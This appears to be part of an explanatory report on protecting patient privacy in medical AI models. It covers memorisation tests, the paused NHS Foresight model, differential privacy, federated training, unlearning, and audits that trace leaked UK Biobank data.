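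The software also tests attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows most of a person's record uses the model to fill in the rest. For example, an attacker who knows everything about a patient except whether they smoke could try both answers and keep the one that makes the model more confident of the patient's known diagnosis. If this works for 80% of patients in the training data and 79% of patients outside it, the model has mostly learned that smoking goes with certain diseases. But if it works for 95% of the training patients and only 79% of the others, the model is leaking information about the people it was trained on.

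Another check covers the model's structure. A decision tree sorts patients into groups through a series of questions, and if one group contains a single patient, anyone who reads the tree may learn that patient's outcome. Output checkers look for the same small-numbers problem in tables.

The resulting report shows how well each attack did, using measures such as the AUC and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, but it does not approve or reject the model. Researchers can use it to fix problems before they ask for release. The environment's staff then consider the results along with how sensitive the data is and who will receive the model. Researchers and staff have to plan for the tests before training starts, because the tests need comparable records that the model has never seen.

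A good test report is weaker evidence of privacy than it appears. Average scores can hide a handful of badly exposed patients, as Knolle and colleagues found, so a reviewer should also see results for the most exposed records. Large models take a lot of computing to test, since a likelihood-ratio attack needs at least one reference model of similar size. The tests also cover only known attacks, and if someone later invents a better one, the platform can't recall copies it has already released.

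Tests for accidental memorisation may also miss deliberate smuggling. Developers commonly store each weight as a 32-bit number, and the last eight bits make almost no difference to a model's predictions. A dishonest researcher could overwrite those bits with patient data. In a model with 250 million weights, those bits would hold 250 megabytes, or 500 bytes for each UK Biobank participant, enough for a long list of diagnosis codes. The platform can erase data hidden this way by rounding the weights before release, but a researcher who writes the training code could hide data in subtler ways.

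Simon Thompson lists challenges for trusted research environments in a conference abstract published by HDR UK (2025), Britain's national institute for health data science. They include reviewing outside training code, judging whether an exported model could re-identify people, and finding staff with the expertise to make that judgment. For models that pose a disclosure risk, he suggests controls such as limiting the number of queries or monitoring the answers.

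Query limits work only if the platform keeps the weights and lets people use the model remotely. In the earlier example, where 1,000 queries gave an attacker a 63% chance of getting a record, a limit of 100 would cut the chance to less than 10%. A determined group could get around the limit by pooling several accounts, so the platform would still have to watch for suspicious patterns.

### Foresight

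Foresight is a generative model trained on the records of about 57 million people, nearly the whole population of England. NHS England paused the project because doctors objected to the use of their patients' data, although the weights were meant to stay in its secure data environment and nobody has reported a leak.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight to predict what would happen to patients after the Covid-19 pandemic. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data held more than 10 billion events, such as diagnoses, admissions and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023. Chris Tomlinson, one of the researchers, described the design in an HDR UK conference abstract. The team joined eight national datasets, including GP and hospital records, into a timeline of codes for each patient, dated to the day, and added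 the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. They then trained a model with 243 million weights to predict the next event. They planned to test it first on Covid-19 admissions and deaths, and then on other illnesses in 2023.

The safeguards treated the model as if it were data. Only approved researchers could use it, and only inside the secure environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing but had no access to the records, the model or its outputs. According to *UK AI 2025*, a set of slides about the project (Ellershaw, 2025), the model's predictions also had to stay in that environment, under the same data sharing agreement as the records.

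These restrictions made sense even though Foresight could not have memorised most of its training data. It has about four weights per person, while the average person contributed about 175 events. But a model doesn't divide its capacity equally among people, so it could have stored close copies of some unusual histories. Membership inference hardly matters here, because almost everyone in England is in the training data. The danger is that someone who knows part of a patient's history could use the model to learn the rest, as Tonekaboni and colleagues tried to do with a much smaller hospital model.

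The project was announced in May 2025. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* said the model could find opportunities for early treatment that might save lives. GPs' leaders said they had not known about the project. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records and had supplied them for Covid-19 research. RCGP (2025), the professional body for GPs, said it wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". A joint committee of RCGP and the British Medical Association called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that NHS England had paused the work by early June.

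Part of the dispute was about who had approved the project. On 30 June a health minister, Baroness Merron, told parliament that the data agreement covered a whole programme of Covid-19 research on heart disease. Her answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* (2025), added that the agreement predated NHS England's independent advisory group on data. The researchers could therefore say that they had permission, but the GPs could say that nobody independent had considered whether that permission covered a generative model of the entire population.

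medConfidential (2025), the campaign group that had also criticised UK Biobank, complained to the Information Commissioner in July. The only account of the outcome comes from the group itself. In medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, it reports that HDR UK, whose heart data centre had arranged the researchers' access, told the regulator that NHS England made all the decisions. The regulator accepted that NHS England was the organisation legally responsible. medConfidential disputes this, partly because a paper the team released in August 2026 tells people who want the data to contact HDR UK first. An address for enquiries is thin evidence of who made the decisions, though the group also quotes the paper as crediting an HDR UK scientist with coordinating approvals.

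The two sides also disagree about whether the model contains patient data. Sam Smith of medConfidential, quoted by the British news site DESIblitz, said that it "almost certainly has patient data embedded in it". NHS England replied that the training data were anonymised, so data protection law did not apply. That reply is unconvincing because, even in de-identified records, a timeline of 175 dated events can single somebody out as easily as the UK Biobank files could. Smith's claim is plausible for some patients, but he gave no test results to support it, and outsiders cannot test the model because they are not allowed to access it.

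medConfidential's complaint about the project's publicity is stronger. The August paper, as the group quotes it, states that the team had trained several versions and measured their performance before the pause, but had not yet asked to export any results. Nobody outside the secure environment could therefore have seen evidence that Foresight worked. The launch announcement was fairly careful and spoke of what the model "could" do. NHS England went further on its own page, where it wrote that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits".

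medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes a rule that would avoid release testing. Researchers could train and test any model inside the secure environment, but only checked findings would leave. A finding might be that a drug works better for a certain type of patient. Other scientists can examine and challenge such a finding, but they cannot do that with a file of weights.

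This would work well for research that uses a model to discover something, but not for a model meant to make predictions about new patients, because a doctor can't get a prediction from a published finding. NHS England could instead keep such a model inside and let hospitals query it, with limits like those Thompson suggests. Hospitals would then depend on a central service, and NHS England would have to check that the answers did not reveal other patients' histories.

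Foresight has not reached that stage. Tomlinson wrote in October 2025 that the project was under governance review and that the team could not release its results. medConfidential reported in 2026 that the project was still paused and that nobody had submitted it to NHS England's advisory group. According to the group, the government has since authorised wider uses of the GP data collected for Covid-19, which may remove the original objection to the project's purpose. The team would still need NHS England's permission to resume.

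## Training methods that reduce leakage

A release test can only detect what a model has already memorised, but developers can also make the model memorise less by changing the training data or the training method. Some of these methods need few extra resources but guarantee nothing, while differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee but usually makes the model perform worse.

### Removing duplicates and identifiers

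Models are more likely to memorise repeated records, so deleting duplicates before training is an easy precaution. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. They also found that models trained on deduplicated data were considerably harder to attack.

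Hospital notes are difficult to deduplicate because clinicians edit the text they copy from earlier notes. Software that searches for long identical passages misses these near-copies, but a model still learns from them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this effect by planting sequences in training data. Membership inference reached an AUC of 0.90 for sequences with ten exact copies and 0.59 for those with one. It still reached 0.68 when about a third of the tokens in each of the ten copies were replaced.

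In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) show how much a model can learn from one patient's overlapping notes. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes from US family practices without removing names. When prompted with details that an appointment reminder might contain (a patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice), the model copied text from that patient's notes in 95.9% of its outputs, drawing on almost three notes on average. The outputs also revealed which patients had had an abortion (AUC 0.91) or had HIV (AUC 0.82). About 36% of the copied text was harmless template wording. When the prompt contained only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age and occupation, the model did no better than chance at revealing diagnoses.

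Deduplication also leaves one copy of every record. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication does not remove medical records that should never have been in the data. One copy can be enough for a record to leak, since Nemecek and colleagues recovered canaries that appeared only once in a small fine-tuning set.

Removing names would have made the appointment-reminder attack harder, but the software that removes them makes mistakes. In tests reported in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), it missed nearly half the mentions of locations and deleted some medication quantities because they looked like dates of birth.

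Software that removes names and addresses would leave the medical history in a record even if it worked perfectly. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on 5,000 artificial patient records and 100 canaries, each listing an invented medicine. An OpenAI tool replaced names and addresses with placeholders but left the medicines, and the models memorised them about as well as they did without the tool. The tool would leave a real patient's rare drug in the record too.

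### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the model, whatever the record contains. It compares training on a dataset D with training on D′, which is the same except that one record is missing or added. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A is the randomized training procedure, and S is any set of models it might produce. The privacy budget ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, a record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

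The definition still allows a model to learn general facts, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, even though these facts also reveal something about smokers who never took part.

The usual way to train with differential privacy is a modified version of ordinary training called DP-SGD. It works with gradients. A record's gradient g is the list of rates at which the loss on that record changes with each weight. Each training step goes as follows:

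1. The software picks a random batch of B records and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
2. It shortens, or "clips", any gradient whose length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit C, by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C). If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays the same. A very unusual patient therefore cannot move the weights further than the limit allows.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by B and updates the weights with the result.
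4. An accounting program works out how much of the privacy budget the training has used so far. Training has to stop before it exceeds the budget.

The privacy budget, ε, can vary with the method used to calculate it, even when the model is the same. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) calculated ε for the same training run in several ways. Simple addition gave 8,421 and a more precise method gave 10, although the noise, and therefore the actual protection, was the same.

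Differential privacy also limits membership inference. As Erlingsson and colleagues set out, any attack on the model must satisfy

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, a negligible δ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can detect at most about 0.74% of members. In the earlier example of 10,000 members among a million people, the attacker would correctly identify at most 74 members and wrongly flag 990 non-members. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which is above 100% and so doesn't constrain the attacker.

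A model trained with ε = 8 may still be well protected, because the formula ignores most of what is known about the noise. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, give an example in which it would allow an attacker to detect 99.95% of members at a 10% false-positive rate. An exact analysis of the same training lowered the limit to 61%. They recommend reporting a different number, μ, for which

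true-positive rate ≤ 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − μ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise follows this curve, ε = 8 with δ = 0.00001 corresponds to a μ of about 1.67. An attacker could then detect at most about 8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for ε = 2, but still useful.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, shows that training entirely with differential privacy can reduce accuracy. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), its ε is at most 2. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had some. But VaultGemma scored 52% on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, compared with 71% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it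 scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 also had newer training data and methods, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. Google puts VaultGemma roughly level with non-private models from five years earlier.

Models trained with differential privacy may also make more false claims. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write about the same subjects. For articles on AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The figure for the original model was 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not measurably improve its accuracy on these subjects. VaultGemma also made more false claims than ordinary Gemma models. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added during training spreads probability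 over more possible next words, including wrong ones. More false claims would be a serious drawback in a model that writes discharge summaries.

In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) also found that private training greatly reduced accuracy. They trained models to assign diagnosis codes to about 45,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, an older hospital dataset in the MIMIC family. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every correct code and adds no wrong ones. The score was 0.52 without privacy and 0.26 with ε = 2. Their best private method, in which two larger private models taught a smaller one, reached 0.33 with ε = 6.

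Membership inference against the non-private model had an AUC of only 0.57. A hospital might reasonably decide that the leak was too small to justify such a loss, as long as it had also checked the leakage for the most exposed patients.

Differentially private training can lower diagnostic performance less when a model is first pretrained on similar medical images. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained models on five collections of chest X-rays, with ε at most 1. Differential privacy lowered the average AUC for diagnosis from 0.85 to 0.67 for models pretrained on everyday photographs, but only from 0.87 to 0.82 for those pretrained on MIMIC-CXR. However, the guarantee covered only the later training, so it did not protect the MIMIC-CXR patients. When the researchers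 protected those patients too, the AUC was 0.77.

The 2025 review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* lists a study of DNA variants in which accuracy fell from 96% to 87% with differential privacy at ε = 1. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* concludes that the noise added by differential privacy limits the method to data with strong, well-understood signals. Noise most easily hides small effects, and many common diseases depend on numerous variants that each have a small effect.

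### Protecting a person rather than a record

Most of these guarantees protect a single record, but a patient may have dozens. If each record has a privacy budget of ε, the simplest rule gives a patient with k records a budget of kε. By that rule, a patient with ten notes at ε = 2 each has a budget of 20, which is too high to guarantee meaningful protection. More precise calculations give lower totals, but the patients with the most notes, who are often the sickest, still get the weakest protection.

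VaultGemma's privacy budget of ε = 2 applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each author. A long document may fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately.

To protect people equally, the software can pick a random batch of patients instead of notes, average the gradients from each patient's notes, and clip each average. This method needs more noise relative to the useful signal because a dataset has fewer patients than notes. Chua and colleagues tested person-level protection on the Enron emails, where one sender had written 5,049 messages and the typical sender had written two. With at most ten emails per sender, the model's perplexity (lower is better) was 19.5 without privacy protection and 28.5 with ε = 8.

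If a woman withdraws her genome from a dataset but her brother's remains, the dataset still reveals a lot about her. Differential privacy limits what her own record adds, but it doesn't limit what her brother's reveals about her. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Genomic Studies Using Selective SNP Hiding* (2021) traces the problem of related records to work by Kifer and Machanavajjhala in 2011. *GenShare* (2021) proposes adding enough noise to published genomic statistics to account for the most closely related family in the dataset. The extra noise makes the statistics less accurate, and the platform has to know which participants are related.

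### Federated training

Hospitals can also train a model together without pooling their records. Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, describe this approach as bringing the code to the data. A central server sends each hospital the current weights. Each hospital trains on its own patients and returns its new weights, or just the changes. The server averages them, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more records:

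w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is the weight returned by hospital k, n_k is its number of records and n is the total. The server sends out the averages and the process repeats.

The data stay at each hospital, but the updates can reveal them. Suppose a hospital sends the gradient for a single patient, and the model's first layer multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_i and adds a constant b. The rules of calculus give

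∂L/∂w_i = x_i × ∂L/∂b

The server can recover an input by dividing the gradient for that input's weight by the gradient for the constant. If the gradient is 14 for the weight attached to age and 0.2 for the constant, the patient is 70.

An update based on several patients mixes their data. To recover the records, an attacker can still start with invented ones, calculate the update they would produce and adjust them until that update matches the real one. Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han used this method in 2019 to recover images and text from gradients. The attack becomes harder when a hospital trains on many patients' data before sending an update.

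Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The individual updates then look random to the server, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. This works poorly with only two hospitals, because either can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. It also makes poisoning harder to catch, because the server can't inspect each hospital's updates for signs of it, a check that Casaletto and colleagues recommend.

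Some developers add differential privacy because the finished model can still memorise patients even when the updates are hidden. In *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026), differential privacy lowered a federated model's F1 score from 0.84 to 0.78 with ε of about 13.4, which is a weak formal guarantee, and to 0.65 with ε of about 6.6. Training also takes longer because the software must clip every record's gradient separately. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025), training time rose from about 8 minutes to 34.

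### Synthetic data

A platform could instead release artificial records, but their safety depends on how the platform generates them. Software that simulates patients from published statistics cannot copy a participant's record because it uses no individual records. However, its output is unlikely to contain undiscovered medical patterns. A generator trained on real patients' data can capture new patterns but may also copy that data, as the image generators tested by Dar and colleagues did.

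Zhao and colleagues had a language model rewrite each record before training. In their published example, when they asked it to paraphrase a record and keep every medical fact, it also kept the name, address and invented medicine. They then told it to replace any rare detail that might identify the patient with a plausible fictional one. This reduced leakage with every rewriting model they tested. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, leakage stayed low even for canaries that appeared 64 times, and the trained model predicted new records almost as well as one trained on the originals. Differential privacy with ε = 8 also kept leakage low but made the predictions worse.

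The rewriting can also introduce medical errors. In the example, the model replaced the invented medicine with imatinib, a cancer drug, although the patient's only listed problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. Researchers often want to study rare details, but the experiment mostly measured how well models predicted ordinary records. The method has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, so using it on real controlled-access records could itself be a breach. A smaller model that a hospital could run locally protected the records less well.

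The privacy guarantee of a generator trained with differential privacy also covers any model trained only on its output. But when Dufour and Duncan trained a model on artificial discharge summaries from such a generator, its F1 score was about 0.22 at every privacy budget they tried, less than half the non-private score.

### When a participant withdraws

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a record's influence from a model already trained on it. For example, if a participant withdraws from a health study after training, the platform can delete her record, but the model's weights still reflect it.

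The surest way to remove a participant's data from a model is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every withdrawal would be very expensive for a large model. Developers can reduce the cost by splitting the data in advance into, for example, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions. A withdrawal would then require retraining only one of the 20 models, though each would learn from less data and might be less accurate.

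Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights, for example by increasing the model's loss on one person's record while continuing to train it on other people's. The model may then stop producing the record but still retain the information. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) cites three studies in which "forgotten" information resurfaced after later changes to a model. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that even routine compression can restore it. Models that had undergone unlearning retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely undid it.

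*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared differential privacy, unlearning and two other methods, and found that the methods applied after training generally balanced privacy and performance more consistently. But it measured leakage by prompting the models, which is an easier test to pass than an attack by someone who has the weights and can alter them.

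Even complete retraining can have side effects. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that removing some people's details can cause a model to memorise other people's. The researchers should therefore test the retrained model for leaks of the remaining participants' data as well as traces of the woman who left.

If the model was originally trained with differential privacy at a small ε, it is already close to what it would have been without any one person's data. This is a good argument that keeping the model after someone withdraws her data does not endanger her privacy. It is a weaker reason to keep the model if she withdrew because she objects to its purpose.

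Unlearning also works only on copies of a model that the researchers control. So a model kept inside a secure environment, as Foresight was meant to be, is much easier to correct than one whose weights they have published.

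## Audits that trace misuse and leaked data

A platform can't ban a seller, demand deletion or ask for a model to be retrained until it knows that data have leaked. UK Biobank learned of the Xianyu listings from an anonymous email. Its Oversight Committee hired an independent risk expert, who concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off. The organisation was already paying a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, but none of its monitoring had flagged any of the listings.

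### Searches, logs and alerts

Within three days of the email, staff had found more than 160 listings by searching the site. The earlier searches probably did not cover Xianyu properly.

Most listings do not offer leaked data. The monitoring company later obtained five datasets linked to Xianyu listings, and four were summary statistics that anyone can download. A platform therefore has to get a sample from each suspicious seller and compare the sample with its own records.

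A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing has leaked. In October 2024, when The Guardian questioned whether unapproved people had obtained UK Biobank data, UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* (2024) cited a search of the internet and dark web that had found no sign of this. That may have been correct at the time, but similar monitoring missed the Xianyu listings 18 months later, and no search would find a file that people share privately.

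Public code sites are easier to monitor because software can read every file on them. UK Biobank scans them daily, and it suspended a major US university after its investigations found that one researcher there had been careless with the data. A file found on such a site proves that the data were exposed, but auditors can't tell from it how many people copied the file before it was removed.

Access logs record which account did what on a platform, and when. After the listings appeared, UK Biobank obtained archived logs from the company that runs its platform. They went back to mid-2024, and the Committee warned that they might be incomplete. Logs like these could show that a particular account exported a table shortly before a listing appeared, but not who was using the account, which is the main question when hospitals report that someone used a colleague's login. They also don't record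 what happened to copies that researchers downloaded in the previous 12 years, and if entries are missing, finding no suspicious export doesn't rule one out.

Software can search logs for unusual behaviour and alert staff. At UK Biobank the alerts came after the behaviour had occurred, but they led the organisation to introduce multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. This stops a stranger with a stolen password, but not a colleague whom the account holder helps to log in.

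Alerts also produce many false alarms. Nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month. If one of them were smuggling data out, and the software caught this person but also flagged 1% of the honest users, staff would have to investigate about 50 innocent researchers as well. The size of an export doesn't reliably indicate smuggling, because the legitimate results of a genetic study can run to millions of rows, more than a table listing every participant would have.

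### Tracing a sample to a project

UK Biobank could trace the leaked samples to projects because it gives each project its own set of participant codes. The same participant might be 2417733 in one project and 5180264 in another, and only UK Biobank can match the two codes.

A few codes are enough to identify the project. If each project's 500,000 codes are drawn at random from five million possible numbers, a code from one project has a one in ten chance of also being in another project's list. The chance that eight codes would all be in another project's list is 0.1^8, or one in 100 million. Across 4,000 projects, the chance of a false match is about one in 25,000. Analysts can also compare the diagnoses next to each code with their own records, which would expose a seller who had invented the table.

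A careful thief could defeat this by replacing the codes with 1, 2, 3 and so on. The medical details would still show that the table came from UK Biobank, but many projects receive the same details. Analysts could not conclusively link the sample dataset in the MUMDATA case to any project.

The codes in a leaked file identify a project, not the individual researcher. For example, the dataset that analysts traced to Shanghai had gone to a project involving two hospitals and two universities. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* forbids researchers from reusing data that a colleague downloaded for a different project. If someone breaks that rule and the data leaks, the codes lead investigators to the wrong team.

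Watermarks can trace leaks more precisely. Clayton and colleagues report that AI-READI, an NIH-funded diabetes dataset that includes retinal images, is watermarked before users download it. If every recipient's copy has a different hidden mark, such as tiny changes to some pixels, the owner can tell which institution's copy leaked. Compressing or editing the images may destroy the mark, though. CHoRUS, an intensive care dataset from the same programme, avoids the problem by not letting users export the data.

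### Checking that copies are gone

UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before it changed its rules in 2024. By the time of the Committee's report, about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Some may have deleted the data and forgotten to confirm it, but UK Biobank could not tell which, and even a confirmation would not have proved that the data was deleted.

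UK Biobank's guide *Confirming data destruction in AMS* has the project leader go through a list of places where data might be, such as laptops, email, cloud storage and backups, state whether each one ever held the data, and select the method used to delete them. The guide warns that emptying a recycle bin may leave copies behind. UK Biobank's *Closing your project* gives commands for overwriting the disk and requires leaders to certify that they have destroyed all backups and wiped any hardware before disposing of it.

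Other repositories use similar forms. ELIXIR Luxembourg (2025), which hosts research data, has project leaders sign a statement that they have reviewed all laboratory computers and the personal devices of staff and students.

These forms help honest researchers find copies they had forgotten, and a false signature gives the platform clear grounds for a sanction. They are weak evidence against dishonest researchers, who are the main concern, because those researchers can sign falsely. An honest researcher may also sign without knowing that a student copied the files onto a memory stick four years earlier.

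UK Biobank's contract also lets it inspect institutions, and the Committee recommended auditing deletions with a focus on the riskiest cases. Finding a copy proves that the institution broke its contract, but inspectors could miss copies on machines that the institution didn't show them.

Inspections are better at measuring the problem than at solving it. Suppose 75 of the 1,500 institutions, or 5%, still have data they should have deleted. If UK Biobank inspected 60 institutions at random and found every copy they held, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 75. On average, it would find three and leave the other 72 undiscovered. Inspecting the riskiest institutions should find more, provided UK Biobank can tell which they are.

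The threat of losing access may be more effective than inspections. When a project leader has not confirmed that data was deleted, UK Biobank asks the institution's leaders to enforce deletion, and it will readmit only institutions that have complied. This gives a university with many active projects a strong reason to press its former researchers to delete the data. The threat has no effect on someone who has left the field or a stranger who copied the data from GitHub.

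### Independent security reviews

An outside reviewer can test a platform's defences without relying on its builders' word, but the result depends on what the platform asks the reviewer to examine. UK Biobank has regular external audits, yet anyone with a working login could still export a modified table of participants. An expert hired to break in from outside would have had no reason to test this, because the people exporting tables already had access.

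The Committee found that the leak did not involve hacking, but recommended an immediate external review of all UK Biobank's systems and a permanent security team. UK Biobank also needed outside experts to approve the platform before it reopened. Testing the new controls on downloads and uploads is more useful than another general audit, because those controls address the actual weakness.

Outsiders can judge an audit better if the platform publishes the audit's scope and results. Before the leak, medConfidential complained in *Annex 4* that UK Biobank would not publish which projects it had exempted from the ban on downloads. Without that list, outsiders cannot check whether an audit covered the exempt projects, which pose the greatest risk of new copies.

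### Planting canaries to catch a model

Participant codes and watermarks help trace a file, but they rarely survive in a recognisable form after a developer trains a model on it. A data owner can prepare for this by planting canaries, which are invented records that each contain a random detail, such as a made-up reference code. The owner can later test whether a model assigns that code a higher probability than expected for a model that wasn't trained on the record.

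Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure for this in 2019, called exposure. Before releasing the data, the owner draws up a list of possible codes and picks one at random for the canary. Later, the owner calculates the model's loss on the canary with each possible code in turn, and ranks the codes from lowest loss to highest:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

If the real code ranks first among 1,024 equally likely candidates, its exposure is 10 − 0 = 10 bits. A model not trained on the canary would rank the code first by chance once in 1,024 times. If the code ranks fourth, its exposure is 10 − 2 = 8 bits, and such a model would rank it fourth or higher once in 256 times. In general, the chance of such a model reaching at least b bits is 1 in 2^b.

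A 10-bit score can look convincing for one model, but false accusations become likely when an owner checks many. Someone who tests 1,000 innocent models and accuses every one that scores 10 bits has about a 62% chance of making at least one false accusation. Planting several canaries reduces this risk, because the chance that two independent canaries both rank first by luck is about one in a million.

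A canary in a health dataset is a record of an invented patient, so it can distort research. Twenty such records would hardly change an average across half a million people, but they could spoil a study of a disease that only 30 of those people have. The platform could tell researchers which records to ignore, but a dishonest researcher would then know which ones to delete. It could instead put the canaries in the documentation, but they would not help trace a leak if the thief took only the data tables.

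A negative result is also weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the data. The developer may have filtered out the canary, or the canary may have appeared too few times for the model to learn it. A single canary among trillions of words would probably leave no usable trace.

### Testing for a whole dataset

An owner who planted nothing can try dataset inference. One record leaves a trace too faint to detect reliably, but the traces of thousands of records add up. The owner takes n records that may have been in the training data and n comparable records that certainly were not, and compares the model's average loss on each group:

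z = (average loss on unused records − average loss on suspected records) / (s × √(2/n))

Here s is the standard deviation of the loss within each group. Suppose training lowers the loss by 0.02 on average and s is 0.3. With 100 records in each group, z is about 0.5, which could easily occur by chance. With 10,000 in each group, z is about 4.7, which would occur by chance less than once in 500,000 tests.

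The calculation assumes that the groups differ only in whether the model trained on them. If they also differ in date or vocabulary, as in the flawed benchmarks described earlier, adding records makes the error worse. Because z grows with the square root of n, a trivial difference in wording can look like overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the data when there are enough records.

In the 2026 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, described earlier, about 13 matched pairs of documents were usually enough to detect the training. But an owner who only compared the model before and after training would have wrongly concluded that it had trained on papers it had never seen, because training on similar papers made the unseen papers easier to predict too.

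In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Jie Zhang and colleagues argue that a data owner can't know the false-positive rate of a membership inference test without having randomised something before release. This is persuasive, and it is a problem for platforms that have already released everything. UK Biobank gave out data on all its participants, so it has no random group of unused records for comparison. It could create one for future releases by withholding the new measurements of, say, 1,000 randomly chosen participants, and researchers would lose very little data.

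Both tests require the probability the model assigns to a text the owner supplies. Anyone with the weights can calculate this privately. Many commercial chatbots return only text, so the owner can only enter the start of a canary and see whether the model completes it, which misses fainter traces.

Testing a company's model can also leak data. A data owner who sends real patient records to the company's servers may break the same rules they are trying to enforce. Canaries avoid this because they don't describe real people, but a company that notices them could filter them out of the training data for later models. The safest arrangement is for the company to let an independent auditor run the test on the company's computers.

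### Provenance records and public summaries

Developers could make many of these audits unnecessary by recording what they train on. A provenance record lists where a dataset came from, who changed it and what its terms allow. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset, including its files, columns and licence, in a form that software can read. A developer's software could then reject any dataset whose licence forbids training.

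Tracing data by its description works only if the description is correct and stays with the data. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who audited more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative, found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and often got it wrong when they gave one. Those were mostly honest mistakes about public data, but somebody selling stolen records would not include the licence. Published checksums can identify an exact copy without any label, but not an edited table.

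Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, following a template from the European Commission. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most text, but they can describe many other sources in general terms.

Readers will therefore rarely be able to identify a single restricted dataset from the summary. If a developer obtained hospital records under a private agreement, the summary may mention only that it used data from third parties. If UK Biobank rows entered the training data through somebody's code repository, the summary might name only GitHub, and the developer might not know the rows were there. The duty also does not cover a specialised model that only reads chest X-rays.

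The summaries can still give an owner a reason to ask questions. The voluntary documentation of some medical models is more useful because it names datasets such as MIMIC-CXR. A platform could use its contract to require every approved user who publishes a model to name the dataset and the project that supplied it.

### Oversight after access is granted

Inoue proposes adding "continuous governance" to the existing checks on applicants, in which a platform keeps monitoring how people use the data after approving their access. Platforms could require reports on use, keep audit logs, control which results leave the platform, and suspend access during an investigation. Funders would require a plan for what happens to the data later. The public could see who has access and for what purpose, for instance on an online dashboard.

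UK Biobank staff already checked whether authors were registered users when they reviewed publications. The Committee's report calls institutions' annual reports on their own compliance "a real-time mechanism" for oversight, but they come only once a year. The people behind the Xianyu listings would not have reported themselves, so the logs and output checks in Inoue's proposal matter more than extra forms.

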